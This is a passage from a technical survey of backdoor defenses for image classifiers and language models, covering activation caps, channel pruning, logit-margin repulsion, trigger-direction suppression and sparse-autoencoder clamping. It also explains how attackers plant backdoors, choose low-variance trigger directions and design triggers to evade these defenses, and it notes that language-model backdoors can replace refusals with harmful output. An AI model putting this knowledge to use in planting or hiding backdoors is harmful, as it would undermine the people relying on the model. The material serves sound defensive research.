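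With the normal setting of two points, UNIT reduced the average success rate of 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.39% to 3.20%, and clean accuracy from 94.26% to 91.77%. Adap-Blend, which is designed to make poisoned images look like clean ones inside the network, was the most resistant attack and still succeeded 15.03% of the time. Cheng and colleagues don't report recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images that the defended model labels correctly.

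On clean models, UNIT reduced accuracy by 0.32 to 2.83 points, depending on the data and the network. The largest drop exceeded the two-point limit, which isn't surprising because the method checks accuracy on only a few hundred images, and an estimate from so few can easily be off by a point.

UNIT had access to 5% of the training set in these tests, or 2,500 images. With only 50 images, the average attack success rate rose to 8.41%, clean accuracy fell to 87.57%, and the Adap-Blend attack succeeded 58.57% of the time. A small sample doesn't show reliably how large normal activations can get, so UNIT sets the limits too low for some neurons and too high for others.

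Capping large activations at the limit worked better than setting them to zero. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate was 5.6% with caps and 15.2% with zeros, and clean accuracy was slightly higher with caps. Cheng and colleagues argue that some neurons respond both to the trigger and to normal features, so setting their large outputs to zero removes useful information, while a cap keeps some of it.

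The placement of the limits also mattered. With limits only in the first two layers, the BadNets patch succeeded 3.19% of the time, but a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass succeeded 74.80% of the time. With limits only in the last two layers, the reflection succeeded 7.95% of the time, but DFST succeeded 34.76% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore has to put limits throughout the network, which also makes clean images more likely to exceed one.

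### Finding clean images in a poisoned data set

Many defenders have no clean data they can trust. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) tried to find some in the poisoned training set. Their method, PAD-FT, takes the images in each class whose labels the model fits best, learns caps from them as MM-BM does, and then retrains only the final layer.

A backdoored model can also fit its poisoned images well, so the selected set may include some of them. In the researchers' experiments, enlarging this set helped at first but eventually lowered clean accuracy and raised the attack success rate. The researchers think the larger sets contained more poisoned images.

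They also ran MM-BM themselves, and it did much worse than in the original papers. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with 10% of the training data poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy.

| Trigger | No defense | MM-BM | Caps from selected images | Caps and retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79% / 91.82% | 28.07% / 87.33% | 28.13% / 83.28% | 6.62% / 85.34% |
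| Blended | 99.76% / 93.69% | 29.11% / 84.57% | 28.47% / 82.97% | 6.56% / 83.40% |
| WaNet | 96.93% / 90.57% | 20.20% / 84.38% | 20.18% / 84.84% | 8.92% / 86.86% |

Using images selected from the poisoned set stopped the attacks about as well as using images known to be clean, although clean accuracy was lower for two of the three triggers. Retraining the final layer accounted for most of the remaining improvement. These results also show that caps can be sensitive to details of the setup. In *MM-BD*, MM-BM had reduced the BadNets attack success rate to 1.8%, with a clean accuracy of 90.6%. Xu, Gu and Sakurai used a different version of the network and different training settings, but didn't investigate which change mattered.

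Clean accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100. With 10% poisoning, MM-BM nearly eliminated all three attacks but lowered clean accuracy by between 7 and 13 points. PAD-FT reduced clean accuracy from 69.43% to 50.56% for the blended trigger.

### Removing channels with high gain

In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) remove suspicious channels without running any images through the model. They reason that a small trigger can reverse the model's decision only if some part of the network amplifies it, so the channels that detect the trigger should have unusually high Lipschitz constants.

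Calculating these constants exactly is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch any vector, and ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. The bound for a channel is therefore the norm of its own weights multiplied by the spectral norms of all earlier layers.

The bound can overstate how strongly a channel responds. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 3 and another by 0.5, so its spectral norm is 3. A second-layer channel with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a norm of 1, so its bound is 1 × 3 = 3. Another channel with weights (3, 4) has a norm of 5, so its bound is 5 × 3 = 15. That channel's true Lipschitz constant is only √(9² + 2²), or about 9.2, because its larger weight applies to the number that the first layer halves.

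All channels in a layer have the same earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare their own weights. For convolutional channels, Zheng and colleagues arrange the filter's weights in a matrix and use its spectral norm as an approximation. They also include the scaling from batch normalization, a standard step that adjusts the range of each channel's output. The method removes every channel whose value exceeds

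mean + u × standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the channel's layer. If the values in a layer average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, setting u to 3 removes channels above 1.6, and setting it to 1 removes those above 1.2. With bell-shaped values, that would be about 0.1% of channels in the first case and 16% in the second.

To check their reasoning, the researchers measured how much the trigger changed each channel's output in a network with a BadNets backdoor. The channels with the largest changes usually had high bounds. But a high bound doesn't prove that a channel belongs to a backdoor. The bound covers the worst possible change to the input, which may look nothing like the trigger, and a channel could also need high gain to detect a faint but useful feature.

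On CIFAR-10 with u = 3, pruning reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet with u = 5, the average success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and clean accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. Pruning took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy fell less than in the tests of caps, but those tests used different models and attacks.

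As the threshold u decreased, the attack success rate usually fell to nearly zero well before clean accuracy started to drop. Against the blended trigger, any value of u between 3 and 5 worked well. The range of effective values was narrowest for the clean-label attack, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because its channels had less extreme bounds. When u was close to zero, the method removed so many channels that the predictions became meaningless, and some attack success rates rose back to 100%.

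The best threshold also depended on the network. For VGG-16 it was about 9, which didn't work for the other networks. The researchers generally recommend a value between 3 and 4. A defender with no images can't check this choice, and even one with clean images can measure the lost accuracy but can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

Removing a channel affects every image that activates it, while a cap affects only images whose activations exceed the limit. Pruning can still do less damage than a cap if it removes only a few channels that matter little for classifying clean images.

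### Attacks designed with these defenses in mind

An attacker who expects limits on activations can try to keep the trigger's activations small. Wang and colleagues tested MMAC against an attacker who had full control of training, full knowledge of the defense and access to the defender's clean images. As this attacker put more emphasis on staying within the limits, the attack success rate after MMAC rose from 2.48% to 53.08%, but the model's clean accuracy without any defense fell from 90.03% to 77.77%, which a buyer might notice. A more moderate version of the attack kept clean accuracy at 88.68% and still succeeded 15.76% of the time after MMAC. No version succeeded more than 5.57% of the time against MMDF.

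UNIT did better in its own tests, reducing the attack success rate to about 1% even when Cheng and colleagues trained models to produce similar activations with and without the trigger. This result isn't directly comparable with MMAC's, because the attacker facing UNIT tried to reduce the overall difference in activations, while the one facing MMAC tried to stay below its limits.

The designers of each defense ran these tests, so an outside attacker might find a better strategy. Some attacks already evade caps without being designed to. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that UNIT falls short against two recent clean-label attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT, and suggest that these attacks change activations too subtly. This agrees with the small changes Tajalli and colleagues measured for Narcissus.

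Channel pruning is similarly weak against the attack mentioned earlier, which keeps the backdoored model's highest channel bound below a clean model's. Pruning might still find an unusual channel because it compares channels only within a layer, but the attack removes much of the evidence that pruning relies on.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

Newer defenses also work on the model's final scores, where the argument that a backdoor must cause a large change is strongest. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues train the model to keep the score of the attacker's class well below the others on clean images, so a trigger has to raise that score further before the model picks the class.

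The method first has to guess which class the attacker chose. It trains a copy of the model to get clean images wrong until its accuracy is close to chance, and picks the class that the damaged model favors most. It then retrains the original model on clean images from the other classes, with a penalty of

max(0, s − b + 3),

where s is the score of the suspected class and b is the highest score of any other class. The penalty disappears once the suspected class is at least 3 behind. Suppose a dog image scores 9 for "dog" and 7.5 for "truck", the suspected class. A trigger that adds 2 to the "truck" score would change the label. If training widens the gap to 3, the same trigger would fail, but one that adds 4 would still succeed.

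Next, the method removes the final-layer inputs whose weights for the suspected class changed most during this training. It finishes with a short round of ordinary training to restore accuracy on that class.

Yang and colleagues used clean images equal in number to 1% of the test set to reduce the average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.80% to 0.53%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%. On ImageNet, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 94.18% to 0.68%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.50% to 82.26%. In one repair they plotted, recovered accuracy rose almost to clean accuracy.

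These losses are smaller than those reported for MMAC and UNIT, but that doesn't prove that limiting scores is better than limiting activations. Logit-Margin Repulsion retrains the model, which can recover lost accuracy or even improve it, while caps leave the weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues compared their method with eight other defenses, but not with MM-BM, MMAC, UNIT or channel Lipschitzness pruning.

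The comparison shows that some older defenses no longer work well. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the model, left an average attack success rate of 24.64% across the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, and I-BAU left 15.94%. DFST succeeded more than 90% of the time against four of the six general-purpose defenses that Yang and colleagues tested alongside their own, but only 0.70% of the time against Logit-Margin Repulsion. UNIT reduced DFST's success rate to 4.02% in its 2024 tests, so it may still be competitive against that attack.

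Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the model, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. Logit-Margin Repulsion reduced the average success rate of three such attacks from 99.77% to 0.72%. The tests of caps and channel pruning described above didn't include such attacks. A defender who learned limits before compressing the model would fit them to a network in which the trigger doesn't yet work.

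The main experiments don't include an attack designed to defeat Logit-Margin Repulsion. An attacker could try to mislead the step that guesses the target class, or plant backdoors for several classes at once, since the method protects against only one. Activation caps don't require guessing the target class. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues tested one such cap, MM-BM, on ten models in which every class was the target of a different trigger. It reduced the average attack success rate to 1.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.3%.

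## When does suppressing a trigger's direction also remove useful information?

A defender who knows the direction in which a trigger shifts representations can shrink only the component along that direction, even if the trigger is too faint for activation caps to stop. The loss of useful information depends on how much clean representations vary along the same direction and whether the model needs that variation to tell classes apart.

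### A linear example

Suppose a trigger shifts every representation by t along some direction, and clean representations have standard deviation σ along it. The defense multiplies each representation's displacement from the clean average along this direction by γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, and leaves all other directions unchanged. This defense isn't radial, so Baheri's theorem doesn't cover it.

A clean component z becomes γz, so the defense moves it by (1 − γ)|z|. Over all clean inputs, the typical (root-mean-square) movement is (1 − γ)σ. The triggered copy starts at z + t and ends at γz + γt. The gap between the two copies shrinks from t to γt, so the defense removes (1 − γ)t of the trigger's effect. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

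(1 − γ)t / ((1 − γ)σ) = t/σ.

The strength of the defense cancels out. The table shows this for t = 4.

| σ | γ | Trigger effect removed | Typical clean disturbance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A gentler defense disturbs clean inputs less, but it also removes proportionally less of the trigger and may fail to stop the attack. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports an experiment that moved the representations of 100 clean images step by step in the trigger direction, in a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the real trigger covers, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. In that model, a defense with γ = 0.6 would leave most of the attack intact.

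### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio t/σ compares two movements, and a small movement can still destroy useful information. Suppose two equally common classes have averages of +0.3 and −0.3 along the trigger direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 around its own average. The overall standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so for t = 4 the ratio is 8, as in the first two rows of the table.

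If values along different directions vary independently and follow normal distributions within each class, the best possible accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S² is the sum over all directions of (distance of each class from the midpoint ÷ standard deviation within a class)². For example, S = 1.5 gives an accuracy of 93.3%. If the trigger direction contributes (0.3/0.4)² = 0.5625 to the S² of 2.25, setting γ to 0 removes that contribution, which lowers S to 1.30 and the best possible accuracy to 90.3%.

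The opposite can happen in a direction with σ = 4. If the classes have the same average there, the variation is noise for classification, and the defender can remove all of it without lowering the best possible accuracy. A backdoored model that learned to respond to the direction might improve on clean inputs, because the noise would no longer affect its scores.

### Why quiet directions suit an attacker

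Theory gives some reason to expect a large t/σ. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh et al., 2026) analyzes linear classifiers trained on two classes of data, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to some examples from one class and relabels them as the other. The more weight the trained classifier puts on the trigger's direction, the better the attack works.

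For training with squared error, they derive this weight for data sets in which the number of examples and the number of dimensions are both large. It is approximately

aα / (b + cα²),

where b doesn't depend on the trigger's direction. If the data vary along the trigger direction independently of the others, with standard deviation σ, then a and c are both proportional to

1 / (λ + τσ²).

Here λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and τ is a positive number that depends on the data and the training problem. The weight is always larger when σ is smaller, because putting weight on a direction in which clean data vary less adds less noise to clean predictions. The most effective trigger direction is therefore the one in which clean data vary least. With λ = τ = 1, the last expression is 0.8 for σ = 0.5 and about 0.06 for σ = 4, so a weak trigger would get about 14 times as much weight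 in the first case.

The formula also explains the paper's title. As α grows, the weight rises to a peak and then falls, because a small weight is enough to classify strongly marked examples correctly. If the attacker can only use a small trigger after training, such as a small sticker, training with a much larger one can weaken the attack.

Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on two classes of CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The logistic regression results closely matched the predictions. Attacks on ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, were again most effective along low-variance directions when results were averaged over 25 runs.

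If attackers choose such directions, suppression disturbs clean inputs very little relative to the trigger effect it removes. But the defender has to know the direction, and Flynn and colleagues don't propose a way to find it. Their experiments also vary the trigger's direction in pixel space, whereas most defenses act on internal representations, where the trigger's effect may lie along a noisier direction. Their theory assumes that the trigger has essentially no overlap with the difference between the classes, which excludes the case above where suppression also removes useful information.

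*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* makes the related claim that clean internal representations are "thin" along the trigger direction once images of the attacker's class are set aside. This claim is part of a geometric explanation, not a measured result. Suppressing the direction could affect the excluded class much more than the others. Suppose nine of ten classes are centered at 0 along the direction and the attacker's class is centered at 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall standard deviation is then 1.3, and a trigger with t = 4 has a ratio of about 3. Setting γ to 0 moves images of the attacker's class by 3.6 on average and the others by about 0.6. Serious damage to that one class could be hard to see in average clean accuracy.

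### Triggers that align with a learned feature

A deep network learns its own features, which can make a backdoor cheaper to plant. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study the simplest model that can do this:

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second term squares the input's component along a direction u, the model's learned feature. If u does not overlap with the trigger direction, training sets β to zero and the model is linear. If u aligns with the trigger (after adjusting for how much the data vary in each direction), the squared term becomes a trigger detector.

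For a trigger along one of the data's independent directions, the attack depends on the trigger's size only through A = t/σ, the same ratio that determines how much sensitivity the model loses to the defense. If the attacker poisons a small fraction π of the source class, the attack's success depends on πA² without alignment and on πA⁴ with it. The table applies the formulas to a model with S = 1.5 and an attack success rate of 90%.

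| Share of the source class poisoned | t/σ needed without alignment | t/σ needed with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

An attacker who poisons very few examples therefore needs a large t/σ, which is also where suppression removes the least useful information. Alignment narrows the defender's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. For the ratio of 8 in the linear example, the attacker would have to poison about 0.3% of the source class with alignment and about 10% without it. At a ratio of 1, the attacker could not succeed by poisoning only a small share.

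The alignment doesn't have to be perfect for the squared term to dominate. With 1% poisoning, an overlap above about 32% of its maximum is enough. When Seddik and Seddik trained the whole model by gradient descent, the overlap was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. On artificial data with the same averages and variation as handwritten digits, one trigger with 1% poisoning succeeded 97% of the time with the aligned feature and 15% of the time without it.

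The paper's discussion of geometry claims that an attacker needs a smaller trigger along directions in which the data vary a lot, but its formula makes A smaller there, which means the attacker needs a larger one. The formula is more reliable, and it agrees with the result of Flynn and colleagues. The experiments put the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, so they don't test which direction requires the smallest trigger.

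In this theory, a clean model has β = 0, so the trigger detector exists only because of the poisoning. If the trigger is hidden, meaning it has no overlap with the difference between the classes, deleting only the squared term would remove nothing that a clean model uses.

The theory also covers triggers whose direction overlaps with useful information. In the earlier example with class averages at +0.3 and −0.3, a shift of 4 toward the other class is ten times the standard deviation within a class. According to the formula, this shift would move more than 99.9% of inputs across the boundary of a model that had never been poisoned, so Seddik and Seddik don't count it as a backdoor. A defender who sees only that the shift changes the label may not be able to tell this case from a backdoor, but suppressing the direction here lowers accuracy by three points.

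### Triggers that are natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this problem is unavoidable because, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof. In one, they pasted realistic hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the labels, so every poisoned picture was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the trained model toward predicting "cat".

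Some triggers work without poisoned training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. Suppressing the antler direction would stop the manipulation but probably also make real deer harder to recognize.

Each kind of defense depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defenses assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's representations, some assume that the trigger is small, and some assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. Channel pruning assumes that a trigger needs unusually high gain. Suppressing a direction assumes that the model doesn't need that direction for anything else.

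Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. To estimate the strength of a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and compared models that had seen different numbers of red squares.

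The practical justification for the assumption is that if some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, an attacker could do better by using that feature. But a feature that an attacker could exploit can still be useful to the model. The argument is also about finding poisoned training examples, whereas a defender who has caught an attacker using a particular sticker already knows the sticker is malicious and only needs to find out what other information its direction carries.

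### Removing a known direction

The most direct measurements of this loss of useful information come from vision transformers, image networks that split a picture into patches and process them together. Karayalçin and colleagues removed each model's trigger direction from its weights, which corresponds to γ = 0. The results differ widely between data sets, which the averages over all 33 models, given earlier, don't show. Each cell below shows the value before and after the edit.

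| Data | Models | Attack success rate | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 84.6% | 95.4% → 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 2.6% → 51.4% | 78.6% → 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 56.4% | 70.7% → 70.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points, so these models relied on very little of what the edit removed. The researchers don't report how much clean representations vary along the trigger directions, so we can't tell whether t/σ was large or whether the models made little use of that variation.

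The edit reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for every combination of attack and dataset except a pattern blended into CIFAR-100 images, where it failed. It may have failed there because a blended pattern looks different in each patch, so the model could be detecting it through several directions instead of one. But the edit worked against the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10.

Karayalçin and colleagues also tested whether the direction causes the backdoor behavior. Adding it to the representations of clean images at one layer made the model assign 93.7% of them to the attacker's class. Subtracting it from the representations of triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%, compared with 64.7% after the weight edit. When they changed only the summary representation that the model uses for its final prediction, these figures fell to 67.6% and 21.3%.

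This edit removes the whole component along the trigger direction, including any part that all clean inputs share. The linear example kept that shared part by measuring from the clean average. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which edits the weights of language models, keeps it by correcting the direction first. For example, if the average clean representation is (4, 0) and the average triggered one is (5, 3), the difference is (1, 3). Subtracting the part that points along (4, 0) leaves (0, 3), and removing the component along (0, 3) doesn't change the clean average.

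In those language models, though, the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions that make the models refuse harmful requests. Removing it therefore weakened the models' safety behavior, which a test of ordinary accuracy could easily miss. The researchers then designed edits that protect the refusal directions, but these edits may have to leave in place any part of the trigger's effect that lies within the protected directions.

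### Penalizing movement toward the attacker's class

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to estimate its direction from clean data. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) do this in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* using class prototypes, which are roughly the average representations of each class. They first use an existing tool to guess the attacker's target class. For every other class, they use the direction from its prototype to the target class's prototype in place of the unknown trigger direction. The two directions agreed well in the last layers of a backdoored network.

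The defense then retrains the model on a small set of clean images and penalizes alignment between the trigger's direction and the gradient of the distance from an image's representation to the prototype of its own class. The penalty is meant to discourage movement toward the attacker's class.

The table shows some of the results, with ordinary retraining on clean images for comparison. The face-image model recognizes ten celebrities, and its trigger is either sunglasses or a tattoo.

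| Data and trigger | Clean accuracy before | After ordinary retraining | After the defense | Attack success rate before → after the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 92.34% | 92.66% | 90.66% | 88.93% → 0.82% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 93.00% | 93.30% | 83.60% | 100.00% → 6.76% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets patch | 96.61% | 97.97% | 97.26% | 83.86% → 0.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Trojan | 56.94% | 55.72% | 41.22% | 98.56% → 21.05% |
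| Faces, tattoo | 78.40% | 92.31% | 86.53% | 72.10% → 2.40% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 93.33% | 98.33% | 71.67% | 86.19% → 4.97% |

Ordinary retraining is the better baseline for measuring how much accuracy the defense loses, because retraining alone can raise accuracy. For example, the tattoo model gained eight points with the defense but would have gained fourteen without the penalty. Compared with ordinary retraining, the defense lowered clean accuracy in all six cases, by between 0.7 and 26.7 points. However, ordinary retraining was not a substitute for the defense, because it left the sunglasses trigger with an attack success rate of 74.45% and hardly affected either Trojan attack.

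Suppressing a trigger's direction can be expected to remove some useful information, because a direction from one class's prototype to another's also separates the two classes. Amula and colleagues found that a weaker penalty preserved clean accuracy but didn't stop the attack. Across all their data sets and attacks, clean accuracy fell by an average of 7% of its original value.

The sunglasses result looks like the natural-feature problem, since sunglasses vary between pictures and cover a part of the face that helps to identify people. The experiment can't confirm this because the face data set is small and the tattoo was a single artificial filter, so the two triggers differ in more than how natural they are. Amula and colleagues also score defenses by averaging the share of clean accuracy kept and the proportional reduction in attack success, without including recovered accuracy. The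 sunglasses defense scores 0.86 out of 1, even though it loses almost a quarter of the model's clean accuracy.

### A filter for each predicted class

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and inserts one new layer to filter out the trigger. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this layer a neural polarizer, after the optical filter that blocks light waves with certain orientations. In its basic form, the layer linearly recombines the channels at each position in the image, so it can suppress a combination of channels, which a cap on individual neurons can't do.

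Zhu and colleagues train the layer without knowing the trigger. They make small image changes that push the model toward a chosen class, then train the layer so that the model ignores these changes but still classifies clean images correctly. This works well only if the chosen class is the attacker's target. When they deliberately used the wrong class, training failed to remove the backdoor.

The defense trains a separate filter layer for each class and runs each image through the model twice. The first pass uses the original model, which predicts the attacker's class if the image contains a working trigger. The second pass applies the filter for the predicted class. If the original model classifies an image as a truck, the "truck" filter has to keep the features of real trucks while removing whatever made the model classify another object as a truck.

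One of their experiments comes close to isolating how much clean accuracy is lost to filtering. They trained the new layer on CIFAR-10 either to preserve clean accuracy alone or to remove triggers as well. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate.

| Trigger | Layer trained only on clean accuracy | Layer also trained to remove triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern | 93.53% / 67.24% | 92.46% / 0.07% |
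| Low-frequency pattern | 92.98% / 92.43% | 91.39% / 1.54% |
| Trojan | 93.39% / 99.97% | 91.76% / 0.01% |

Removing the trigger lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points. The prototype method lost much more clean accuracy against its own Trojan attack on CIFAR-10, but the models aren't directly comparable because this paper poisoned 10% of the training data and the prototype paper poisoned 1%.

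The filter needs enough clean images to learn which information to keep. With 2,500 images, clean accuracy averaged 91.84% over seven attacks, compared with 93.10% for the undefended models. With only 50 images, it fell to 88.88%, and the average attack success rate rose from 0.46% to 3.46%. Placing the filter layer early in the network also reduced accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, each class has a filter, a linear projection that makes the backdoored model's output uncorrelated with whether an input is poisoned. The proof requires that different inputs have different representations, so it doesn't apply if the trigger completely overwrites the original content. It also doesn't limit how much useful information the projection removes, and the output could still depend on the trigger in more complicated ways even with zero correlation.

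A second theorem bounds the attack success rate by how often a small image change, up to a given size, can push the filtered model to the class the original model predicted. The bound covers the real trigger only if the trigger changes the image by no more than that size, and a conspicuous sticker or a pair of sunglasses might change it more.

### Other triggers may still work

These defenses all target one trigger or an estimate of its direction, and their designers judge them largely by whether the original trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) found that a model can stop responding to the original trigger and still be easy to manipulate. The researchers applied two existing repair methods to backdoored CIFAR-10 models. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a cleaner copy of itself.

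| Repair method | Attack success rate with the original trigger | With other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 7–10% | 63–85% |

A model guessing at random among ten classes would choose the attacker's class 10% of the time, so by the usual measure both methods had almost removed the backdoor. The researchers also retrained models on correctly labeled images that carried the original trigger. This generally stopped that trigger from working, but other patterns often still worked.

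One explanation is that a network maps many different images to similar representations. The original trigger shifts a representation toward the attacker's class, and other image changes can produce a similar shift. Retraining against one pattern may teach the model to ignore that pattern without changing how later layers respond to the shift.

It is unclear how much of this vulnerability comes from the backdoor, because small, carefully chosen changes can also fool many image classifiers that nobody has poisoned. The changes in these tests could be as large as an eighth of the brightness range, about ten times the size of the faint chessboard trigger. Each change was tailored to one image and model, so the tests didn't find a single pattern that an attacker could reuse. The main results also don't include the same test on models without a backdoor, which would be the most informative comparison.

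Karayalçin and colleagues provide some independent evidence on the shared direction. They made small changes to clean images to cause errors in backdoored vision transformers. For two inconspicuous triggers, changes that made the model predict the attacker's class also tended to shift the middle layers' representations in the trigger direction. For a visible patch, this tendency appeared only in the final layers, where any images assigned to the attacker's class would be expected to have similar representations.

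If several triggers rely on one direction, removing that direction from the model could stop all of them, which retraining against a single pattern can't guarantee. After their weight edit, Karayalçin and colleagues report attack success only for the original triggers, so their results don't show whether the edit also stops other triggers that use the same direction.

A low attack success rate shows only that a model no longer responds to the trigger used in the test. To learn whether the backdoor is gone, an evaluator must also measure how easily other image changes lead to the attacker's class, and compare the result with a clean model of the same design. If other triggers succeed 80% of the time on both models, the repair has left only an ordinary weakness. If they succeed 80% of the time on the repaired model but only 30% on the clean one, much of the backdoor probably remains.

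## Do limits and contractions work against backdoors in language models?

Some limits and contractions work, but shrinking a whole representation usually achieves little because most language models rescale their representations at every layer. Defenses that change selected parts of the computation work better. Two from 2026 cut attack success rates from above 90% to below 15% in most tests, one by resetting suspicious features and the other by flattening suspicious attention patterns. A third, which gathers backdoor representations together instead of shrinking them, did about as well. Only one of the three studies tested how its defense affects ordinary open-ended text.

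### Why shrinking a whole vector does little

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a representation for each token at every layer. Most current models apply RMSNorm, the rescaling step described earlier, before each main step of a layer. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) gives the formula. Each entry xᵢ becomes

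yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / √(mean of the squared entries + ε),

where γᵢ is a learned weight and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Suppose both weights are 1 and ε is 0.00001. The mean of the squared entries is 12.5 for the vector (3, 4) and 3.125 for half of it, (1.5, 2). Dividing each vector by the square root of its mean plus ε gives about (0.849, 1.131) in both cases, with a difference of about one part in a million. Normalization therefore almost completely undoes the halving. It can undo norm clipping in the same way, because clipping also multiplies the whole vector by a single factor.

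*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that this holds for any rescaling of the input, and *Layer Normalization* (2016) showed the same for an older method that also subtracts the average of the entries. *HELM* (2025) proves it for a version of RMSNorm designed for hyperbolic language models. A radial defense just before such a step would therefore do nothing, even in hyperbolic space. The minimum in Baheri's theorem is zero there, as it is for any classifier that uses only direction.

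Shrinking can still have an effect later, because most models add each step's output to the vector as it was before rescaling. Suppose a step adds (1, 0) to (3, 4), which gives (4, 4). If the defender halves the vector first, the step still adds (1, 0), but the result is (2.5, 2), which points in a different direction. The next rescaling can't undo that. However, this affects clean and triggered text alike.

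An activation cap still has an effect after rescaling because it changes the vector's direction. Capping (3, 4) at 3.5 gives (3, 3.5), which RMSNorm turns into about (0.92, 1.07). Without the cap, the first entry would be 0.85 after RMSNorm, so limiting one activation slightly enlarges all the others.

Size may also be a poor sign of a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models and measured the length of the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The length was too similar in clean and backdoored models to help detect backdoors.

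Language models also differ from image classifiers in what a repair must fix. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), recent pruning defenses for language models mostly target models that classify text, where the goal is to correct a flipped label. A backdoor in a chatbot can instead change a whole answer, for example by replacing a refusal with harmful instructions.

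### Resetting suspicious features

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, intervene through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list (about 131,000 for one of their models). Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and most activities are zero. Its decoder multiplies each activity by that feature's direction and adds up the results to approximate the original representation. Each feature is meant to respond to just one thing, unlike a single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things.

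The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's target. The method compares each feature's activity on the inputs to be protected with its activity on a small set of clean inputs, using the score

|average on protected inputs − average on clean inputs| / (standard deviation on clean inputs + a small constant).

It selects the highest-scoring features and replaces their activities with reference values from a model without the backdoor. Everything else stays the same, including the part of the representation that the autoencoder fails to capture, so the representation moves only along the selected features' directions.

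Zeng and colleagues call this clamping, but it does more than an activation cap. In one backdoored model, the trigger raised one feature's average activity from 0.4 to 14.1 and lowered another's from 13.0 to zero. Clamping can reduce the first and restore the second, while a cap can only reduce the first.

The selection step depends on the share of protected inputs that carry the trigger. If all of them do, the first feature's average rises by 13.7, but if only 1% do, it rises by about 0.14 and may not stand out. Zeng and colleagues don't report this share.

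They tested three language models on news topics, sentiment and a safety data set of harmful requests. The triggers were a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. Dirty-label attacks change the labels of the poisoned examples, while clean-label attacks don't. The table gives averages over the three triggers, with reference values from the original pretrained model. Each cell shows the value before and after clamping.

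| Model | Attack type | Attack success, news and sentiment | Clean accuracy, news and sentiment | Attack success, harmful requests |
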